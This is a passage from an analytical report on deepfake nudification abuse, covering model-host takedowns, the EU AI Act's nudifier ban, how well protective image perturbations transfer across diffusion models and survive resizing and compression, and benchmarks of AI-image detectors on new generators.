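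Kamachee and colleagues make a similar point about timing. They wrote about video in 2025 because they thought its dominant models were just becoming established. Developers' record so far is discouraging. Alibaba reported scoring and filtering all of Wan 2.1's training data, without giving details, but the Wan family still came to dominate sexual video. Of the ten developers' technical reports, six did not mention filtering the data, and none described testing a model after hostile fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply.

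Researchers are developing more durable safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method by Abdalla and colleagues that let a model resist up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit pictures but still learn from harmless ones. Someone intent on misuse can train for longer or choose a model without the safeguard.

One objection is that a single careless developer undoes the work of nine careful ones. Kamachee and colleagues reply with their argument about friction and point to online piracy, where one review concluded that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while a forged nude has no legal version. But many of the people who make these pictures are teenagers, who may well lose interest if the first few tools they try refuse. The disagreement is mainly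 about how many people behave like this, which none of these studies measured.

### Deleting models from a host

Hosts are well placed to make abuse harder, partly because a few people upload so many of the models. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded all of the "Celebrity" models, including one that had uploaded 975. Closing a few dozen accounts could have removed a noticeable share of these models.

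Model hosts can catch some models that produce child abuse material but may overlook others. Civitai said that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing such material, and Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site that advertised photorealistic depictions of minors. However, many model files still contain the captions used in training, and Wagner and Cetinic found terms for sexualised children in about 5.6% of the files with readable captions. Many of these may be cartoon models, since anime is popular on the site, but moderators who look only at titles and sample pictures would not have noticed the terms.

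In May 2025, under pressure from card payment processors, Civitai announced that it would remove all models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000. Users had a short warning and organised to save copies. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names that hid their purpose. 404 Media found them only because Wagner and Cetinic supplied a list of what Civitai had deleted.

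Kamachee and colleagues note that Hugging Face was slow to respond, and that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months after the first removal requests. The deletions may have reduced access, since only about one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face and the copies were harder for a casual visitor to find. But the users who saved the files presumably started with the models people wanted most, and the reporter could count only the copies on one host. People had also downloaded the "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times by January 2025, and a host cannot delete files from users' own disks.

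The deletions change little for the woman with the holiday photograph, because nobody had uploaded a LoRA of her face and the stranger can alter that one photograph with a general editor. Taking down face models mostly helps people whom strangers already want to depict.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

Lawmakers can push companies in the same direction. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used for deepfakes, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, of 8 July 2026, amends the EU's AI Act. Since 2 December, companies may not offer systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit pictures, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's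 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Companies may still offer a system that has adequate technical safeguards against such use, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the June vote. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban therefore applies to general image generators and chatbots as well as to sites that exist to undress people. A company that runs its own model can comply by blocking requests.

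On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that ten sites were checked, and that together they had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone was under Estonian law. Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) said that none of the sites had effective safeguards, while Mantzarlis wrote, more cautiously, that nobody can verify the safeguards. The party also said that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban.

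A check on day one shows that the threat of a fine had not made these sites close beforehand, but it cannot show whether enforcement will work. If ten sites receive 38 million visits a month, a large amount of abuse may pass through a few websites, whatever models they run. A regulator could block ten websites or cut off their funding more easily than it could change ten million home computers.

The European Commission reports in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that it has sent questions to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps from spreading. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argued in October, in *Targeted and Ignored*, that EU law puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. They searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members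 of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to them, including 46 women. The headline figure of one in six women members includes pages that only put a member's name and portrait beside a link to an undressing tool, and old search results whose content may never have existed. The search found live manipulated pictures of eight members, all women.

Shultz and colleagues also asked for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and it is unclear how far it does. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes text about placing an "AI system" on the market, putting it into service or using it, and a file of weights is not obviously a system. Köver writes that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. This spares the original developer, as the campaign group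 AlgorithmWatch wanted. The group had warned that making developers liable for every misuse by others would stifle open research and leave the market to a few large companies. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, adds that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems, and that someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people would count as a provider. He thinks it is not self-evident whether someone who only distributes weights is covered.

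If he is right, the ban covers the nudification sites and the people who make specialised add-ons, but may not cover the few base models underneath, where Kamachee and colleagues think action would do the most good. It is also unclear whether the ban covers the stranger who edits at home. Alexandersson believes it applies to private individuals, but the Parliament's press release refers to "deployers", a term that in the original AI Act of 2024 excluded people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The stranger could still be prosecuted for posting the picture, because an EU directive of 2024 requires member states to make it a crime to produce and publish sexually explicit forgeries of real people. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

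## Does a perturbation still work on a model it was not made for?

If most misuse depends on a few model families at any one time, the owner of a photograph could in principle protect it against all of them. But a misuser may still choose a version or design that the owner did not prepare for. Researchers test how well a perturbation works in that case by computing it on one model and editing the protected picture with another. How much of the protection carries over depends mainly on how closely related the two models are, and partly on what the researchers count as a spoiled edit.

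### Scoring a spoiled edit

In most of these tests, researchers edit the original photograph and the protected copy with the same instruction and the same random starting noise, then measure how much the results differ.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, compares two pictures pixel by pixel. It takes the average squared difference between their pixel values (MSE) and puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

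PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

The more similar two pictures are, the higher the score. Two pictures whose pixel values typically differ by 25 out of 255 score about 20 decibels, and halving that difference adds 6 decibels.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, follows human judgement more closely. It passes both pictures through a neural network trained on images and compares the network's internal features. Identical pictures score 0, and a higher score means people would probably find the pictures more different.

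The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two sets of pictures, such as the edits of 500 protected photographs and the edits of the 500 originals. A network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets are in the average and spread of those features. With only one feature, it would be

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is a set's average and σ its standard deviation. If one set has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has 8 and 3, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. The real measure uses many features and also accounts for how they vary together.

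A good protection should make the edit of the protected photograph look nothing like the edit of the original, which gives a low PSNR and a high LPIPS and FID. However, a misuser has no edit of the original to match. If the instruction is to change a woman's clothes, the editor might produce a different dress on the protected copy, and this would count as disruption on all three scores even if the forgery were just as convincing. Zhang and colleagues describe such a case, in which the editor turned a fisheye lens into a pinhole on a protected picture, as instructed, but the colours shifted from blue to dark grey. They count this as a success for the protection.

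### Versions of one model

The easiest test is to move from one version of a model to the next. Zhao and colleagues computed six published protections on the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ε at 16/255. The six were PhotoGuard, Mist, DiffusionGuard, two methods that target the denoiser (AdvDM and SDS) and one designed for inpainting (AdvPaint). They ran 2,100 edits of portraits, objects and animals, then edited the same protected pictures with version 2.0.

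| Protection | PSNR on 1.5 | PSNR on 2.0 | FID on 1.5 | FID on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 13.9 | 78.8 | 67.4 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 14.2 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 14.2 | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 15.3 | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 15.1 | 60.4 | 56.1 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 15.7 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| None, but compressed | 22.2 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 |

The protections worked almost as well on version 2.0. By PSNR, four of the six were slightly stronger there, while by FID all six were between 3% and 14% weaker. The bottom row is a baseline for the others. Even an unprotected photograph scores only about 22 decibels after compression, because editors magnify small differences.

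Zhao and colleagues also used a model trained on people's preferences, which scores an edit for visible flaws and for following the instruction, without comparing it with another edit. On version 1.5, edits of unprotected pictures scored about 0.1, and edits of pictures with AdvDM scored 0.03. The AdvDM edits were therefore very different from the edits of the originals but looked almost as good, which is bad for the photograph's owner. Edits of pictures with DiffusionGuard scored −0.46, a much better result for the owner. On version 2.0, the gap between DiffusionGuard and the unprotected pictures was about a third smaller.

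Hong, Son and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss in *DIA*. Their perturbation protects against editors that run the denoiser in reverse to find the noise that would regenerate the photograph, then run it forwards with a new instruction. A forger using such an editor wants everything outside the edited area to stay the same, so Hong and colleagues measured how well the background survived. A perturbation computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the background's PSNR on that model by 5 decibels, from 23.8 to 18.8. About half of the effect carried over to later versions. Depending on the variant of the method, the drop was 2.2 or 3.2 decibels on version 2.0 and 2.5 or 2.7 on version 2.1. Hong and colleagues present this as evidence that the protection generalises, but they also list limited transfer between models among its weaknesses.

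The single perturbation that Lee and colleagues add to every picture also transferred well within the Stable Diffusion family. They computed it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ε at 10/255 and tested it on real photographs. A lower PSNR means a stronger effect. The PSNR was 14.7 on version 1.5, 14.8 on version 1.4, 12.9 on version 2.0 and 13.8 on InstructPix2Pix, an editor derived from Stable Diffusion. PhotoGuard's encoder attack showed the same pattern in their tests. The stronger effect on version 2.0 more likely comes from that model's sensitivity to any change in its input than from the perturbation's design. Adding random noise of the same strength and editing the result with each model would show how much of the effect comes from the design.

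Much of this transfer probably comes from models sharing an encoder. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a perturbation aimed at the encoder also works on other models with the same encoder. A developer who trains a new denoiser can keep the old encoder. Hong and colleagues' method depends on a long chain of denoising steps, which may be why it lost more of its effect.

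### A new design of model

Stable Diffusion 3 is a harder test because it is a diffusion transformer. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 3, then edited 100 protected pictures with each model. The table gives the PSNR for a method that disrupts the connections between words in the instruction and parts of the picture. Lower scores mean stronger protection.

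| Edited with | Computed on SD 1.4 | Computed on InstructPix2Pix | Computed on SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 17.9 |

Zhang and colleagues' choice of surrogate model made little difference on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but a large difference on Stable Diffusion 3. There, a perturbation computed on either of the two older models scored about 3 decibels higher than one computed on Stable Diffusion 3 itself, so it did about half as much damage by squared error.

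Zhang and colleagues designed TDAE to improve transfer. Adding it to the perturbation from Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the score on Stable Diffusion 3 from 20.9 to 19.9 decibels. It also strengthened the perturbation computed directly on Stable Diffusion 3, lowering the score from 17.9 to 16.5. The gap between a known and an unknown model was about 3 decibels with or without TDAE. TDAE is useful because it makes perturbations stronger in general, but in this test it did not make them depend less on the choice of surrogate.

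Zhao and colleagues tested models less similar to the surrogate. They took pictures protected on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and edited them with Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. They report that all five edited the protected pictures about as well as clean ones. They support this with examples but give no scores for these edits, so the examples cannot show how often the protection still worked.

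A separate experiment suggests that the choice of surrogate was the problem. Zhao and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist directly on Step1X-Edit, a diffusion transformer, and the protections then disrupted it badly, with PSNR scores between 17.7 and 20.1 and an FID of 118 to 126. Perturbations can therefore disrupt transformers, but the owner needs the right surrogate. The protections made the edits look worse but did not stop the editor from following its instructions. On a measure of how well a picture matches a text, the spoiled edits scored 20.6 to 21.3, compared with 20.4 for edits of clean pictures.

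Kim and colleagues report much better transfer for BlurGuard. They computed the perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on two diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it reached an FID of 118, compared with 125 when they computed it on that model. On FLUX.1-dev the figures were 74 and 85. PhotoGuard kept over 90% of its effect by the same comparison. The tests were quite different from those in the other two papers, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

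| | Computed on | Edited with | Kind of edit | Basis for judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit and three others | Written instruction | Examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | SD 1.4 | SD 3 | Written instruction | PSNR and four other measures |
| Kim and colleagues | SD 1.4 | SD 3.5, FLUX.1-dev | New version of a partly noised picture | FID and four other measures, after clean-up |

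Kim and colleagues used an older kind of editing, in which the model adds noise to the photograph and regenerates the whole picture from a description. A disturbed starting point has more chance to affect the result there than in an instruction editor, which refers to a clean copy of the latent, though the paper does not compare the two directly.

FLUX.1-dev was also hard to disturb by any method. BlurGuard reached an FID of only 85 when computed on FLUX.1-dev itself, compared with 154 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so most of the effect carried over, but the effect was modest. Kim and colleagues applied seven kinds of clean-up to each protected picture and kept the result where the protection did worst. This is a strict test of the protection, but the tables do not include unprotected pictures that went through the same clean-up, so some of the FID of 74 may come from the clean-up itself.

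A protected photograph could therefore produce a measurably different edit on FLUX and still give a forger something usable. The examples from Zhao and colleagues come closer to showing whether a forger could use the edit, which is what the photograph's owner cares about, but the scores from Kim and colleagues are more systematic evidence. A test that scored many edits made with Qwen-Image or FLUX on whether a viewer would accept them as genuine would tell us more than either. UniDef's premise that all diffusion models share a weakness also needs this kind of test.

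Perturbations had almost no effect on a different kind of tool when Kim and colleagues tried their protected portraits on SimSwap, a face-swapping program built on a GAN. With BlurGuard, the swapped pictures from protected and unprotected portraits had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.4 decibels when compared with each other, which is a typical difference of 3 out of 255 per pixel value. The protected and unprotected portraits themselves differed by about the same amount, so SimSwap did not magnify the change. Kim and colleagues describe this as strong performance across different kinds of generator, but their figures show only that BlurGuard had more effect than its rivals.

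### One surrogate or several

An owner who can use only one surrogate should choose Stable Diffusion 3 from the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. This choice gives up half a decibel of protection on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two on InstructPix2Pix, but the worst score across the three models is 18.6, compared with about 21 for either of the older surrogates (lower is better). The worst-case version of an ensemble is based on the same reasoning.

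The same figures suggest that adding surrogates helps only when they differ. Perturbations made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with InstructPix2Pix failed on Stable Diffusion 3 by almost exactly the same amount, so an ensemble of those two would probably fail there too. Le and colleagues' ensemble contained only Stable Diffusion models, so their results don't settle whether the surrogates need to differ.

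Adding a transformer to the ensemble might not make the perturbation work on all transformers either. Zhao and colleagues argue that a perturbation computed on Step1X-Edit can transfer poorly to a model from the FLUX family, although both are diffusion transformers. A convincing test of ensembles would compute one perturbation on an older U-Net and transformers from two developers, using the same ε as for a single surrogate. It would then compare this perturbation with the one from the best single surrogate on a third developer's model.

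### Resizing and compression

A photograph usually changes between the owner's phone and a misuser's editor, even if nobody is trying to remove the protection. Phones take pictures of 10 megapixels or more, and Guo and colleagues point out that editors first shrink them to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. This divides the width and height of a 12-megapixel photograph by a factor between 1.7 and 7.1, and the owner does not know which.

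Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If the editor halves the width and height, each block of four pixels becomes one. Changes of +4, −4, +4 and −4 in a block average to 0, while four changes of +4 average to 4. Projected gradient descent chooses a direction for each pixel, so neighbouring changes in a large photograph mostly cancel. Guo and colleagues show that if the perturbation consists equally of coarse and fine patterns, dividing the width and height by s leaves 1/s² of its energy, so a reduction by 4 leaves a sixteenth.

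On 2-megapixel photographs, a perturbation computed at full size changed the edit by an LPIPS of 0.157 without shrinking, 0.077 after a reduction by a factor of 2, and 0.044 after a reduction by a factor of 3. Computing the perturbation on a one-megapixel copy and then enlarging the perturbation worked better, but only for some sizes. On FLUX.2-klein, an open-weight diffusion transformer, the LPIPS from one such perturbation fell from 0.189 at a reduction of 2 to 0.077 at a reduction of 8.

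The owner can treat the possible sizes as she would treat several surrogate models. The standard approach is to maximise the average effect over random sizes, but Guo and colleagues found that this neglects the ends of the range. With their own loss, the averaged version scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on FLUX.2-klein for reductions of up to 6, and 0.38 at a reduction of 8. Their method, SRIM, instead works at each step on the size at which the protection is currently weakest. It therefore targets the worst case rather than the average, and it takes no more computation.

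One perturbation gives limited protection across a range of sizes. The editor responds most to patterns of a certain coarseness, measured after the picture is shrunk. A pattern with the right coarseness after a reduction by 2 is too fine after a reduction by 8, and the shrinking may remove it. To cover several sizes, the owner has to divide her perturbation budget among patterns of different coarseness. Guo and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the best achievable protection falls only with the logarithm of the range. Covering a fourfold range of sizes thus loses roughly twice as much protection as covering a twofold range.

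On full-resolution photographs, SRIM's weakest result on the FLUX.2 editors was 2.3 to 2.4 times as strong as that of the best earlier protection. SRIM also beat its rivals with a quarter of their ε. This is probably the best evidence that a perturbation can disrupt a recent transformer under realistic handling. But the method assumes that the photograph's owner has the encoder used by the editor's family. FLUX.2's encoder is public, so she could prepare for FLUX.2 and any later model that keeps the encoder. Against a new family with a new encoder, she would be in the same position as in the earlier tests.

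Compression has a smaller but consistent effect. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the PSNR of edits to images protected with DiffusionGuard from 15.2 to 18.4, bringing them closer to edits of the unprotected original. The score rose from 13.8 to 16.9 for AdvPaint, but only from 15.7 to 16.3 for AdvDM. With ε halved to 8/255, compression raised the DiffusionGuard score to 20.3, within 2 decibels of the score for an unprotected compressed picture. Lee and colleagues' shared perturbation lost less protection, with its score rising from 14.2 to 15.9.

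Zhao and colleagues also found that reconstructing the picture with a different generative model largely removes the protection, and any editor can then alter it.

Kim and colleagues measured how much protection remained after their seven kinds of clean-up. BlurGuard kept 93% of its FID, while PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist and SDS kept between 39% and 48%. These percentages overstate BlurGuard's advantage because its protection was much weaker before clean-up. Its FID fell from 116 to 108, while PhotoGuard's fell from 202 to 92. BlurGuard still had the highest FID of the five after clean-up, about 10% above AdvDM, the next best.

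Most methods also work less well on small pictures. PhotoGuard's LPIPS after clean-up fell from 0.27 on pictures 512 pixels wide to 0.07 on pictures 128 pixels wide, and BlurGuard's fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Profile pictures are often about 128 pixels wide, though a forger has less to gain from such a small picture.

### Damage to the photograph

A larger ε does more visible damage to the photograph. Zhao and colleagues compared protected pictures with their originals at ε = 16/255 using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. The LPIPS was 0.46 for PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM, 0.39 for SDS, 0.34 for AdvPaint and 0.26 for DiffusionGuard. The spoiled edits of PhotoGuard's pictures differed from normal edits by 0.55, so by this measure PhotoGuard damaged the owner's photograph nearly as much as the forgery. Zhao and colleagues consider this ε to be at the upper limit of what anyone would realistically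 use.

Other papers report milder damage. Zhang and colleagues found LPIPS scores of 0.22 to 0.25 and PSNR scores of 34 to 36 decibels, and describe the changes as largely imperceptible. Kim and colleagues measured LPIPS scores of 0.34 for PhotoGuard and 0.21 for BlurGuard on pictures of animals and objects. Their scores on portraits were only 0.06 to 0.16, but in that test the perturbation covered only the face, and the faces were small in the pictures. LPIPS averages over the whole picture, so a blotchy face in a large, clean landscape can get a low score even though most people would notice the face first.

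Halving ε to 8/255 makes the perturbation much less visible. In tests by Kim and colleagues, PhotoGuard's visible damage to the image fell from 0.34 to 0.06. The protection also weakens, though less steeply. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the smaller ε lowered the FID of the spoiled edits by 24% to 49%, even though the misuser used the exact model the owner had prepared for. Little protection may remain after compression or a change of model.

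SRIM suggests a better trade-off for full-size photographs, since it had a stronger effect with a smaller ε. When a large photograph is shrunk for the editing model, each new pixel averages many original ones, so small changes in the same direction survive. This helps only if the owner posts a large file. Many social networks shrink pictures themselves, and the perturbation then has to survive two reductions.

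### Fixed pictures and changing models

The strongest argument against relying on perturbations is that misusers can move to new models, while the owner of a photograph cannot update copies that other people have already saved.

Kim and colleagues point out that this reverses an advantage that perturbations have elsewhere. In research on fooling image classifiers, the designer of a perturbation can study a clean-up method and then adapt to it, and many clean-up methods have failed for this reason. The owner of a photograph has to perturb it before knowing which clean-up method will be used.

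An old perturbation may still work on new models that keep the encoder it targets, so the protection lasts about as long as misusers keep using that encoder. This could be a short time, given how quickly people took up Flux.

Supporters, including Salman and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, reply that a perturbation only has to make forgery harder. Suppose a protection spoils edits on 60% of commonly used editors. It stops 60% of people who try one editor at random and then give up, 36% of those willing to try two, and 22% of those willing to try three.

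The reply therefore depends on how many editors people try and which ones they choose first. Cui and colleagues found many pictures from Stable Diffusion and SDXL on the message board they studied, which offers some support because these models resemble the usual surrogates. But they counted only fully synthetic pictures, not edited photographs, and perturbations are meant to protect photographs from editing. The transfer tests above also did not include SDXL.

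However, the perturbation may add no effort for someone whose editor differs from the surrogate. Someone whose first edit fails may also need little effort, since moving to another public demo takes a few seconds and most of the models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested behind such demos complied with an abusive request. A distorted result is also less discouraging than a refusal, because the user may think the tool is bad and look for a better one.

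The scores in this section describe images, and even perfect scores would not show how many people a perturbation would deter. Researchers could measure deterrence by giving volunteers protected and unprotected photographs, asking them to make a harmless edit, such as a new background, with any tools they choose, and recording how many give up and after how long. Such an experiment would probably still underestimate the persistence of someone with a grudge against a particular woman.

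Kim and colleagues also point out that if an unprotected copy of the photograph is public, a misuser can edit that one instead. This limit applies to casual and determined misusers alike. Zhao and colleagues justify publishing their results partly by warning of a false sense of security. If the woman with the holiday photograph believes that a perturbation makes her pictures safe, she might post more of them, and the safety of all of them would depend on which editor someone else uses.

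## Do detectors recognise models they have never seen?

Developers can prepare detectors, like perturbations, only for generators that already exist. Most detectors now available to download miss nearly all images from generators released in 2025 and 2026. Some do much better after retraining on newer images, but retraining can also make them flag more real photographs as AI-generated.

### Two kinds of mistake

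A detector gives each picture a score and flags it as synthetic if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Researchers often report a single accuracy figure, which doesn't show whether the errors are missed synthetic pictures or wrongly flagged photographs. If half the test pictures are synthetic, a detector that never flags anything is 50% accurate, the same as random guessing. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) found that cropping test pictures instead of resizing them improved accuracy, but mainly because detectors then recognised more of the real photographs. It is therefore better to look separately at the share of synthetic pictures a detector catches and the share of photographs it correctly passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

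Some tests report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic picture scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph. If three synthetic pictures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two photographs score 0.4 and 0.1, the synthetic picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A high AUC means that a good threshold exists, but a user still has to find it, and it may be different for a new generator.

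### Detectors as people download them

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested detectors as a journalist or moderator would probably use them. They downloaded 23 versions of 16 published detectors and ran them without retraining, leaving every threshold at 0.5. They took test images from 12 existing collections covering 291 generators, and only resized and rescaled them as each detector requires.

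Across the collections of real and synthetic pictures, the best detector averaged 75% accuracy and the worst 37.5%. Average accuracy was 87% on ProGAN, an early GAN, and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 24% on Midjourney v7, 21% on Flux Dev and 18% on Adobe's Firefly v4. A coin toss would score 50%, so the detectors must have passed most pictures from the three newer generators as real.

The detector that Park and Owens trained on pictures from thousands of generators did best, coming first on eight of the 12 collections. This supports their view that variety in the training data matters. Their lead may be slightly inflated, though, because one of the 12 collections comes from their own work, and the average detector did worse on it than on any other. Detectors with narrower training were inconsistent. SAFE was 3% accurate on one collection and 99.8% accurate on another. Three versions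 of AIDE that differ only in their training pictures scored about 50 points apart on a collection of pictures from recent generators. A detector's published score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on pictures from other sources.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, used only recent generators and counted real pictures flagged as synthetic separately from synthetic pictures that were missed. Their collection, published in November, has 126,600 synthetic pictures from 26 generators and an equal number of real pictures of similar subjects, taken from the web. Fourteen of the generators date from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and 16 of the 26 are open-weight. They removed the metadata and saved every picture as a JPEG at the highest quality, so that a detector could not rely on the file type.

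Ding and colleagues first ran 15 detectors with the weights their developers had released. Most were about 50% accurate because they passed almost everything as real. Changing the threshold would have helped little, since the synthetic pictures scored barely higher than the photographs. They then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection, or 12,660 pictures, and tested them on the rest. Finally, they tested the retrained detectors on DailyBench, a collection which other researchers compiled. Each cell in the table gives the share of photographs correctly passed, then the share of synthetic pictures caught.

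| Detector | As released | After retraining | Retrained, on DailyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 96%, 9% | 83%, 87% | 49%, 84% |
| UnivFD (2023) | 55%, 51% | 78%, 79% | 14%, 92% |
| AIDE (2025) | 99%, 0.1% | 86%, 88% | 21%, 84% |
| LTD (2026) | 96%, 4% | 76%, 98% | 10%, 94% |
| Ding and colleagues' own | none | 90%, 87% | 74%, 65% |

Retraining raised the share of synthetic pictures that AIDE caught from 0.1% to 88%. The design could evidently recognise pictures from recent generators and had lacked suitable training data. However, the main test used the same 26 generators as the retraining, so these results do not show how well the retrained detectors would do on an unseen generator.

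### Unfamiliar photographs

On DailyBench, the retrained detectors caught most of the synthetic pictures, but the four existing designs in the table also wrongly flagged between 51% and 90% of the real photographs. Ding and colleagues' own detector was more balanced but still wrongly flagged 26%.

The detectors' errors on DailyBench seem to come more from its photographs, which have a different source from those used in training, than from unseen generators. Two of DailyBench's seven generators, FLUX.1 and a version of Qwen-Image, were missing from the training pictures. Ding and colleagues' detector was 74% accurate on the first and 82% on the second, compared with an average of 70% for the whole collection. The photographs may have caused errors because websites usually compress the pictures they display, and saving a file again at the highest quality leaves most traces of that compression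 in place. The retrained detectors may have learned to treat those traces as a sign that a picture was real, as Duan's detector did with JPEG files. Cameras and websites missing from the training data can therefore cause errors too, and more training on synthetic pictures alone would not fix them.

### A contest for purpose-built detectors

Detectors do much better when well-equipped teams build them for a contest. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 511 registered participants and 20 valid final entries. The organisers supplied training pictures from 20 open-weight generators and kept most of the strongest recent generators for later rounds. The last round had 2,500 pictures, about half of them real and the rest from ten generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT Image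 1.5. The organisers matched the real and synthetic pictures in subject, size and compression, and put half of all the pictures through one to five random alterations, such as cropping, blurring, added noise or repeated compression.

The organisers ranked the entries by AUC, so the results do not show accuracy on real and synthetic pictures separately. In the last round, the winning team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, scored 0.997 on unaltered pictures and 0.971 on pictures altered in the ways they typically are online. The ninth-placed team scored almost the same on unaltered pictures, 0.995, but only 0.837 on altered ones.

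The best teams added training pictures of their own. Ant Group's detector trained on millions of pictures, including output from Qwen-Image, the FLUX models, Seedream, GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro. The runner-up trained on output from Z-Image, a version of which appeared in the last round. These detectors had therefore trained on output from some of the generators that the organisers had held back, or from close relatives of them. This is good evidence that a determined team can keep up with current generators, but weaker evidence about how well detectors recognise a model that nobody has sampled yet.

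Such detectors are large but affordable for a company. The runner-up's entry, with 14 billion parameters, processes about 2.2 pictures a second on one data-centre graphics card, so a social network that received a million pictures a day would need about six cards.

### Forgeries that people had passed around

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *WildAIGC-Bench* from news events and rumours instead of a list of generators. Language models searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts for suspected forgeries, and people checked the evidence for each one, such as an admission by its creator or the discovery of the original photograph. The collection, published in October, has 600 synthetic or edited pictures and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Yu and colleagues kept the pictures as they found them, including compressed copies and screenshots, except for 126 that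 they cropped to remove surrounding text. Often nobody knows which model produced the forgery.

The study tested 24 detectors. Ten were dedicated classifiers, six combined a model that handles language and images with training in forgery detection, and eight were general-purpose AI models asked to judge each picture and give a short reason.

| | Forgeries caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
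| Dedicated detectors (average) | 28% | 12% |
| Specialised language-and-image models (average) | 39% | 18% |
| General-purpose AI models (average) | 52% | 6% |
| B-Free, the best dedicated detector | 36% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60% | 1.6% |

All ten dedicated detectors had lower balanced accuracy on this collection than their average on eight older ones. Balanced accuracy fell most for two detectors that Yu and colleagues had built. One of these, PE-518, averaged 95% on the older collections but scored 61% on this one. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the photographs, but caught only 23% of the forgeries.

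General-purpose models probably did better partly because they could use information about the event shown. One model flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, and its explanation mentioned that the real sign had survived the wildfire. Captions and visible watermarks also helped. Cropping 12 posts removed both an indication that AI had produced the picture and the text describing the event, and the average share caught by the general-purpose models fell by 45 percentage points. Yu and colleagues add that the models may have seen some of these pictures before. None of this would help much with an altered holiday photograph of a private person, which has no news coverage to check it against.

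The detectors often missed different forgeries. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed, so flagging every picture that either one flagged would have caught 73% of the forgeries and wrongly flagged at most 4.7% of the photographs. But for 222 of the 600 forgeries, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors gave the verdict "real".

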